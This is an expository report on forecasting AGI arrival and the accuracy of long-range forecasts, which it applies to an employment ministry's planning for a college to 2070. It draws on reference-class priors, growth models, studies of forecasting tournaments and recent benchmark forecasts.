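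AGI resembles the second case because it requires abilities that no system has yet shown, which is a reason not to rely on computation alone. Shulman countered that new algorithms often work poorly on old hardware, so researchers may find them only once the hardware exists. Because the evidence is mixed, it is reasonable to average estimates based on several measures of time and effort, as Davidson did.

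Estimating an arrival date from effort also requires a forecast of future effort. If the number of AI researchers stops growing, each 1% increase in their total work takes longer than the last, and the yearly chance of AGI falls. Planners who measure effort by computation have to predict how much developers will spend on it, which may be as hard as predicting AGI.

The result of Gott's rule also depends on what is counted. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people who wonder when AGI will arrive, instead of counting years. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling before it arrives. At 11% growth a year, a randomly chosen person from this group would have an even chance of being less than seven years away from AGI. Caves's objection applies here too, because the growth rate gives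 no information about how hard AGI is to build.

### Reference classes and starting dates

The value of 1/300 depends on which past projects resemble AGI. Davidson used four reference classes, or sets of comparable cases, and considered all of the arguments from them fairly weak:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. Davidson drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50, because a list of successes leaves out the failures.
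- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been only two, the yearly chance should be below 1/130.
- Well-known mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year.
- Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. A value above 1/100 for each would imply that too many of them would soon arrive.

A forecaster who can't choose among values of p can start with several and update their weights using the record so far. Suppose 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 each start with a third of the weight. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% for 1/10, 61% for 1/100 and 94% for 1/1,000, so by the end of 2020 their weights are about 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

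A more basic objection is that AGI has no trials. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, argued that speaking of a "first trial" or giving it a probability makes no sense. If AGI requires ten breakthroughs in sequence, for example, researchers could not have built it in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which AGI required several separate achievements. When these gave the same chance of success within the first 100 years, the chance by 2036 rose, but by less than a factor of two. This answers the objection to how the method spreads probability over time, but the overall probability still depends on judgment.

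The starting date matters less than one might expect. With yearly trials and p at 1/300, starting in 2000 gives a 4.8% chance by 2036, and starting in 1650 gives 2.3%. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the chance drops to 0.22%, but only because each ancient year counts as much as a modern one. Davidson also weighted each year by the world's population, which is much like counting person-years. With this weighting, the 7,000 years before 1956 amount to only 168 trials, and the chance by 2036 is 2.9%.

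### When direct evidence takes over

Critics say that evidence about AI itself soon outweighs priors based on time and effort already spent, and Davidson largely agrees. The method is less useful when forecasters can measure how much of the work remains, and there is no reason to use it to predict an iPhone's release after Apple has announced the date.

How much a prior still matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose a forecaster sees a development that is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The next table shows Davidson's low, central and high estimates after updating on this evidence, and after updating on evidence ten times as strong.

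| Starting probability | Evidence favors AGI by 10 to 1 | Evidence favors AGI by 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 18% | 69% | 96% |

People who start from different priors will still disagree widely when the evidence is moderate. In 2021, Karnofsky considered both the prior and AI research, and put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The prior mainly persuaded him that such forecasts did not need extraordinary proof.

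### Extrapolating the world economy

Other forecasters start with economic growth, which would show the effects of a transformation whatever its cause. In a paper from 2000, Hanson described history as a sequence of growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled at a fairly steady pace within each mode, and far faster than in the one before.

In Hanson's later timeline, the economy doubled about every 870 years between 3700 and 800 BC, and about every 16 years between 1966 and 2018. Another jump as large as this latest one would cut the doubling time to a little over three months. In 2000 Hanson treated the pattern as weak evidence that a new mode might begin within a century, and there have been too few transitions for it to be much stronger evidence than that.

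Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simple form, without the random shocks that Roodman added, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is yearly world output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output follows

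Y = C / (D − t)^(1/B)

where t is the date, C is another constant and D is the date at which output becomes infinite. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion ten years before D and about $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. That makes B about 0.56. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by almost half and takes about a third of the time remaining.

The acceleration comes from technology. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, skills and machines, which doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, each of these inputs produces twice as much, so output rises fourfold. With four times as much to invest, the economy can then triple all four in the next generation, and output rises ninefold. Many standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the world becomes.

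The random shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars. With these shocks, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. In the model, growth is almost certain to explode eventually.

Infinite output is impossible, so the model has to fail before that date. One year before it, the economy would be doubling in under four months, which is too fast for people to build factories or adopt new inventions. The equation omits such delays because it treats inventions as spreading instantly, and it also omits natural resources. When Roodman added resources to a related model, output exploded and then collapsed as the economy used them up. He therefore takes the result as a sign that growth is unstable and could rise or fall sharply. A planner can use the date as a warning that today's growth rates may not last until mid-century, but not as a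 forecast of output in 2046.

The model's record is mixed even before that point. When Roodman ran it from a starting date of 10,000 BC, the median date for the explosion was 1527. It also underestimated growth in the 19th century and has overestimated it since 1990. For the end of 2026, the simple curve implies growth of about 9% a year, roughly three times the actual rate. Refitting the model would probably give a later date for the explosion.

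The ancient data are also weak. The figure for 10,000 BC is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by an assumed $400 each. The historians who produced many of the population figures admit they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky". The early data that the curve fits closely are therefore partly other people's assumptions.

### From a distribution to a horizon

To turn an arrival distribution into a horizon, the planner finds the date by which the cumulative probability reaches the chosen share. Under Gott's rule, that date is 70 × q / (1 − q) years after the end of 2026, where q is the chosen share. For yearly trials with p = 1/300, 369 replaces 70 in this formula.

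The table also includes a constant chance of 2.1% a year, which roughly matches the expert panel's answers. The last row is about explosive growth rather than AGI, and assumes the errors around 2047 follow a bell curve.

| Distribution | 50% | 80% | 95% | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule since 1956 | 2096 | 2306 | 3356 | 39% |
| Yearly trials, p = 1/300 | 2395 | 3502 | 9037 | 11% |
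| Constant 2.1% a year | 2059 | 2102 | 2168 | 61% |
| Roodman's model | 2047 | 2054 | 2060 | Over 99% |

The 95% dates show why a planner shouldn't automatically ask for a very high share. Under Gott's rule and yearly trials, each further failure lowers the chance of success, so the last few percent stretch over thousands of years. No decision the ministry faces needs a horizon of 9037. Roodman's dates are close together only because they are calculated on the assumption that the equation is right.

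A planner who gives some weight to several distributions should average their probabilities for each date, not the dates. If yearly trials and the constant 2.1% get equal weight, the combined probability reaches 50% in about 2107. Averaging the two medians would give 2227, by which point the combined probability is about 67%.

If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of never arriving, no horizon can contain 95% of the probability. The planner can instead pick a horizon that covers a chosen share of the cases in which AGI arrives, and separately report the chance that it never does.

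If the chance of arrival is 2.1% a year, the ministry's study has to look ahead to 2112 to cover 80% of the probability and include ten years of effects even in the latest of those cases. That horizon would make sense for a commitment lasting into the next century, but not for a college that closes in 2070.

The useful figure for the college is the chance that AGI arrives while the building is still in use. The three AGI estimates range from 11% to 61%. Even 11% is high enough to justify checking how the college would fare if AGI arrived early, so ministry officials can start without first agreeing on a reference class.

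## How accuracy changes with distance

AGI is only one of the things that could affect the ministry's college. Officials also want forecasts of the number of workers, economic growth and later governments' policies, all as far ahead as 2070. Before paying for these, they can check whether past forecasts that looked this far ahead were useful.

To do this, they find old forecasts of a similar variable at a similar range, score them, and score a simple baseline on the same questions. The forecasters' skill is the share of the baseline's error that they removed:

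skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

If forecasters scored 0.05 and predicting the base rate would have scored 0.10, their skill was 50%. The predictability horizon is the point at which skill falls to zero.

Few old forecasts are clear enough to score this way. The best exception covers 25 years of world politics.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and other well-educated people in 1988 and 1997. Nobody could fully check the forecasts until 2022.

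Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would break away. People counted as experts if they said they had worked or published on the topic. There were 4 proliferation experts in 1988, and 11 proliferation experts and 9 border experts in 1997.

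Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The table shows the Brier scores. The base-rate column gives the score for always forecasting the true frequency for that range. This is a demanding baseline because no one could have known that frequency at the time.

| Topic and range | Experts | Others | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
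| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecast error grew by about 0.002 with each additional year of distance for proliferation and 0.005 for borders. At 25 years, the proliferation experts still had a skill of about 50%, while everyone's skill on borders had fallen to about 12%. The border forecasts were therefore close to their predictability horizon, at least when skill is measured against the base rate.

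Forecasts can have low error without showing skill. The proliferation experts had their lowest error at five years, but by these rounded scores they had no skill at that horizon. Only 2% of the five-year questions ended in a change, so forecasts based on the base rate alone were nearly perfect and left the experts almost no room to improve on them.

Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Experts gave the countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average chance of 72%, while other forecasters gave them 52%. For the countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. When experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. For the border changes that happened, experts gave an average chance of 37%, slightly less than the others' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues think a plausible reason for the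 difference is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has few firm principles about when borders move.

In both areas, range and expertise together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. What people were forecasting probably mattered much more than how far ahead they were looking.

### How much the study can support

The researchers chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They concede that this meant asking easy questions about a calm period of history. The study is therefore evidence that some political outcomes are predictable over 25 years, but it cannot show how common such outcomes are.

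The samples are also very small. The proliferation results rest on three events, the weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. If North Korea had never tested, and experts had given it the same 72% as the others, the experts' 25-year score would have risen from 0.05 to about 0.07. The base rate's score would have fallen to about 0.07, erasing the experts' advantage.

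The forecasters also worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and answering only in steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to choose zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Better conditions might have improved the forecasts. But the conditions don't easily explain why the border experts had no advantage, since the proliferation experts worked just as quickly and still beat the non-experts.

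In 1997 the researchers also asked about the chance of nuclear war. Proliferation experts gave an average of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave 13% and 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Forecasters can score well in decades without a catastrophe just by thinking one unlikely, so a good record from those decades is weak evidence of how well they would foresee one.

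The study also suggests two ways to improve long-range forecasts. Averaging several people's answers helped most at 25 years, probably because much of their disagreement at that range was random error. Forecasters can also check their long-range answers against their short-range ones. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event within five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, for 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their answers too little for longer periods.

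The researchers extended the trend in the scores to look beyond 25 years. If the trend holds, forecasts about borders would become no better than always answering 50% soon after 50 years, while the proliferation experts would still beat that baseline after a century. Always answering 50% is a poor strategy for rare events, so beating it doesn't show that forecasts about borders are useful for 50 years.

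### The supposed five-year limit

People who believe that research has shown forecasting to be futile beyond about five years usually have in mind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy in this research had "declined toward chance five years out".

In the book's comparison, accuracy was only a little lower for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years, than for forecasts of one or two years. The next table converts the book's scores into percentages. Open Philanthropy published those scores with its own review of long-range forecasting.

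| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Experts predicted only a small share of what happened at either range, and that share was about a fifth smaller at the longer one. They did better than random guessing but struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators.

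The book could not have shown that forecasts fail beyond five years, because it included only a few forecasts of ten years or more. Tetlock and colleagues now say it had no data bearing directly on the question.

Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, also leaves the question open, because most of its forecasts had ranges of one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. The project's best performers, known as superforecasters, were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy may decline slowly, but a year is too short to tell how they would do over 20 years.

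### Why old forecasts teach so little

People have published long-range forecasts for decades, so it seems natural to go back and count how many came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from these records and found seven obstacles:

- Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge.
- Even for precise ones, nobody may have collected the data needed to check them.
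- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.
- There is usually no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard or easy.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check.
- Few studies were designed to reveal which methods made forecasts better.
- Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones a planner needs today.

A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is precise enough to score, and it was about 3% too high. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988". Without a definition of "reliable", whether that forecast was right depends on who judges it.

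The best-known set of old technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% were rated accurate (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years.

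Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these 100 forecasts, 45% of which came true. If they gave each one a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, which is far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. They may have meant a lower probability, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations that they thought worth bets at odds of up to about five to one, or a probability of 83%. They presumably considered the first 100 more likely than that, and even at 83% they would have scored 0.39.

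This is good evidence of overconfidence, but we can't learn much from it about how predictable technology was, because no one asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. Getting 45% right would be impressive if most informed people had expected 10% of the innovations, but poor if they had expected 60%. Some forecasts were also so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true.

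Later studies covered more forecasts but did not solve these problems. Fye and colleagues evaluated a large collection in 2013, and Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up by Mullins (2018) that aimed to judge at least 400 forecasts with ranges of ten years or more. Muehlhauser thinks a study by Kott and Perconti (2018) shares many of the same limitations.

Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some odd results. A 1978 forecast put the 1990 employment rate of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 at 55.2%. The actual rate was 58.5%, fairly close for a 12-year forecast, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. The method also had no sensible way to handle a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Mullins still included such forecasts in the comparison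 with random guesses about dates. Muehlhauser finds that baseline unconvincing in both this study and the one by Fye and colleagues.

An employment ministry could still use the underlying collection by scoring its employment forecasts against the trend at the time. The ministry should not treat the overall success rate as the chance that its own forecast will come true.

### Why distant questions can look easier

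Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems because users state probabilities and the sites keep records. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, analyzed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Only 1,369 had horizons longer than five years, but these scored best.

| Range | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
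| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The third column shows what the forecasters would have scored if events had happened exactly as often as they predicted. This score depends only on how close their probabilities were to 0% or 100%. The gap between it and the actual score hardly changes with range, so nearly all of the improvement comes from forecasters giving more extreme probabilities on the distant questions.

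That probably reflects the choice of questions. Suppose one set of questions covers events that happen 5% of the time, and another covers events that happen 40% of the time. A forecaster who knows only these base rates would get a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.05 on the first set and 0.24 on the second. If the distant questions are mostly of the first kind and next year's are mostly of the second, the forecaster will seem better at predicting distant events than next year's.

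Across 798 Metaculus questions, Dillon found that the site's combined forecasts were less accurate at longer ranges, as might be expected. They scored 0.151 at ranges under a year and about 0.17 at longer ones (lower is better). The two sites differ in their questions and scoring methods, so neither result alone shows how distance affects accuracy.

One way to adjust for difficulty is to compare forecasts made at different times on the same question, such as forecasts of an election result made three years ahead and one month ahead. After this adjustment, earlier forecasts score worse than later ones on both sites, though the effect is very small. On PredictionBook, this is an example of Simpson's paradox, because accuracy falls with distance for a given question but appears to rise when all the questions are pooled.

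This comparison also has a weakness. News often settles a question shortly before its closing date, which makes late forecasts look good but is little evidence of how accuracy differs between 10 and 20 years.

The same data are too thin to locate a predictability horizon. With one type of curve fitted to the Metaculus forecasts, accuracy falls to chance after about 3.6 years; with another, it does so after about 75 days. For PredictionBook, the two curves give about 18 years and less than a day. Planners should be suspicious of any single number for how far ahead people can predict, especially one that comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

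A more practical finding is that on both sites, events happened less often than forecasters expected, and the bias seemed to grow with range. Most questions ask whether something new will happen, and people may be reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible. Dillon fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using only people who had made at least 25 forecasts. For ranges over five years it was

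corrected probability = 0.86 × forecast − 0.11

which turns 80% into 58% and 50% into 32%. When Dillon tested the corrections on the other half of the data, those for longer ranges were not very well calibrated, so they show only the direction in which to adjust. If officials hear that a new technology has an 80% chance of replacing most office work by 2040, they should probably lower that figure, unless the forecaster has already made allowance for this bias.

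### Which variables stay predictable

Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations did badly, but they sensibly thought that trends involving large numbers of people were easier to project than events that depend on unique circumstances. Forecasting records for population, economic growth and political events broadly fit this view.

Population is the most predictable of the three. The UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by less than 5%, while assuming no change would have been off by more than 40%. Errors for single countries tend to be larger, because migration matters more and because mistakes about different countries partly cancel out in the world total. Still, everyone who will be 44 or older in 2070 will have been born by the end of 2026, so the ministry can estimate the number of older workers quite well from current records, mortality and migration. It has to forecast births to estimate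 the number of younger ones, and it can't tell from a head count how many will have jobs.

Economic growth is much harder to forecast. Breitung and Knüppel found that forecasts are informative only about two quarters ahead. Beyond that, forecasters have to rely on the long-run average, which is itself uncertain.

Over a few years, the two sources of error can be about the same size. Suppose each year's growth differs from the average by about two percentage points, in either direction and independently of other years. These differences partly cancel out, so the resulting error in the size of the economy grows only with the square root of time. An error in the average itself never cancels out. The table compares the two errors, assuming expected growth of 2.5% a year.

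| Forecast ends | Typical error from yearly surprises | Error if average growth is really 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | 4% |
| 2050 | 10% | 26% |
| 2070 | 13% | 53% |
| 2100 | 17% | 105% |

By 2100, uncertainty about the average growth rate matters about six times as much as uncertainty about year-to-year swings. Better forecasts of the next recession would therefore do almost nothing to improve an estimate of the economy at the end of the century. If average growth could plausibly be between 1.5% and 3.5%, the economy of 2100 will be between 3 and 13 times its present size. A century-long growth forecast should always be a range, because a single figure is of little use to someone deciding how much the country can afford to promise.

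Political events vary most in how far ahead they can be predicted. Muehlhauser thinks it is probably impossible to predict better than chance which party will hold a majority two elections from now. Yet experts had considerable success over 25 years in predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons. A government's nuclear program leaves signs for years before a test, while events in the final week can decide a close election.

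The ministry can therefore use a demographic projection to 2070 and an economic forecast whose range widens over time. It has no reason to pay for a forecast of who will be in government then. The money would be better spent checking whether the college would still work under a government that wanted to cut its budget.

### Shrinking a distant forecast

A forecast can lose accuracy with distance and still be useful. The ministry can allow for the lost accuracy by moving the forecast part of the way toward what usually happens. To do so, it needs to know how quickly errors grow.

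Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* gives one of the few estimates of how accuracy changes with distance. Its author, David Bernard, used eight randomized trials of programs such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries. Each trial measured outcomes several times, over periods of up to 20 years. Bernard predicted the later results from the early ones using a surrogate index, a statistical method that estimates how early and late outcomes are related in a separate set of people, then applies that relationship to the trial's early results.

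Because the trials measured things as different as income and weight, Bernard expressed all effects in standard deviations. The predictions were too low by 0.047 standard deviations on average, so he added that amount to all of them. He then compared predictions of the same outcome made from different distances, so that differences in difficulty between questions wouldn't distort the result. The squared error rose by about 0.0009 with each additional year of distance, roughly in a straight line, although there were too few data to rule out a curve.

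The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031 a year, so the data are compatible with no increase or with an increase more than three times as fast as estimated.

How far to shrink a forecast depends on how the error compares with the real differences between programs. If all programs have similar effects, an unusual forecast is probably a mistake. If their effects vary widely, it is more believable. In Bernard's data the true effects had a variance of 0.054, which gives the forecast a weight of

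weight = 1 / (1 + 0.0009 × years / 0.054)

The rest of the weight goes to the typical effect of similar programs. The table shows the result for the central estimate and the upper end of the confidence interval.

| Years ahead | Weight, central estimate | Weight, fastest plausible growth in error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 81% |
| 24 | 71% | 42% |
| 44 | 58% | 28% |
| 74 | 45% | 19% |

These weights are probably too high, because the model assumes that a forecast zero years ahead has no error. The figures for 44 and 74 years are well beyond the 20 years of data. If error grew at an increasing rate, the weight could fall to 10% after 68 years, but if the growth slowed, that could take more than 13,000 years. Bernard also warns that trials with long follow-ups may be unusual, since researchers may be more likely to keep studying programs with good early results.

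Suppose that a consultant tells the ministry that the college's graduates will earn $2,000 a year more in 2050 than they would have otherwise, and that similar colleges have typically raised earnings by $500. If the ministry's programs resemble the ones in the trials, the central estimate gives

$500 + 0.71 × ($2,000 − $500) = $1,565

If error grows at the faster rate, the estimated increase in earnings is $1,130. If the college needs to raise earnings by $1,000 to be worth building, officials can go ahead under either assumption. If it needs to raise them by $1,300, the decision depends on how quickly forecast error grows, and officials would be wiser to start with a smaller building that they can extend later.

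## How far AI forecasts have reached so far

A college that starts small can add classrooms later, but only if officials notice in time that AI is changing the skills employers want. They can estimate how much warning to expect by looking at how earlier AI forecasts turned out. Most AI forecasts that are precise enough to score are only a few years old, so their results cover horizons of about one to three years.

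### Three years ahead

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and specialists in these fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to each of four AI results that later occurred.

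| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving one particular score a low probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because many scores are possible, but AI did better than people expected on all four. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They were not independent, since faster progress in language models could produce all four, so the table is closer to evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones.

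The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Because the forecasters expected too much of industrial plants, general caution about technology doesn't explain why they expected too little of software.

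Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did worse than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but even the median did not beat the trend line. A planner without a good reason to expect otherwise should therefore start from the trend. Assuming no change would have been a poor choice for the AI questions, where scores rose even more than people expected.

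### Can short forecasts vouch for long ones?

The tournament's organizers tested whether forecasters who were more accurate over three years held distinctive views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Estimates of long-run risk can't be checked until 2100, and these results offer no clear way to choose among them based on short-run accuracy.

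Skill and risk estimates could still be related, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. Researchers would then observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Among 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about that size.

More questions would reduce this problem, but someone could still be very good at forecasting a test score three years ahead and no better than anyone else at forecasting the risk of human extinction by 2100. The first mostly requires judging a trend, while the second depends on things like whether people can control machines that nobody has built yet.

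The ministry therefore can't choose a forecaster for 2070 by checking who was right about 2025, but it can use short-range results to rule out forecasters who do much worse than others. Members of the public who answered the same questions, for example, scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favor the experts' view by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91). As with the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, years without the event are only weak evidence of which group understands it better.

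### One year ahead

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They could also give 80% intervals. The research group Epoch AI later compared the forecasts with the results.

| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
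| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

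The forecasts of test scores were good. Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, and on average the forecast intervals contained the result 81% of the time. The forecasters were much less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half and predicted three times as much public concern as there was.

An outdated starting figure accounts for about 40% of the error in the revenue forecast. The survey's figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

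Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. This risk is greater for studies with distant end dates, because there is more time for a measure to be dropped.

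The respondents were unusually interested in AI and came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Those who did were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected such machines later, so, as in the tournament, short-range results did not settle a long-range disagreement.

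A single product launch could upset even a one-year forecast. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The panel can answer the same question more than once, so its organizers can see how views change. They also collect written reasons, which help explain disagreements.

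In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

The survey closed on September 15, 2025. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved one of the problems less than a year later, by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and that several mathematicians coordinated them but did not contribute as subject experts. An AI proof of the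 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

The median expert's 10% works out to about 4.5% a year if "by 2027" means the end of that year. Mathematicians working without AI had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 4% a year. The experts' near-term forecast for AI was about the same as that record, though they may not have calculated it this way.

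A single success doesn't prove that 10% was wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But a second solution within three months and the tournament's earlier underestimate of AI in mathematics both make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

The panelists weighed the same evidence differently. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within about a year and a half. OpenAI solved it first, 20 months after that statement. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Many with low forecasts also thought a solution would require a new kind of AI system.

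Others doubted the early dates because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends its "unhurried" evaluation, which looks for broad acceptance based on human understanding as well as correctness. A forecaster who expected a proof in 2026 and one who expected no prize before 2028 could both be right. When the ministry asks for the date of a change, it has to specify whether it means when AI can do something or when an institution accepts the result.

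### Forecasts that don't fit together

In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's task time horizon. On April 20 the best model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

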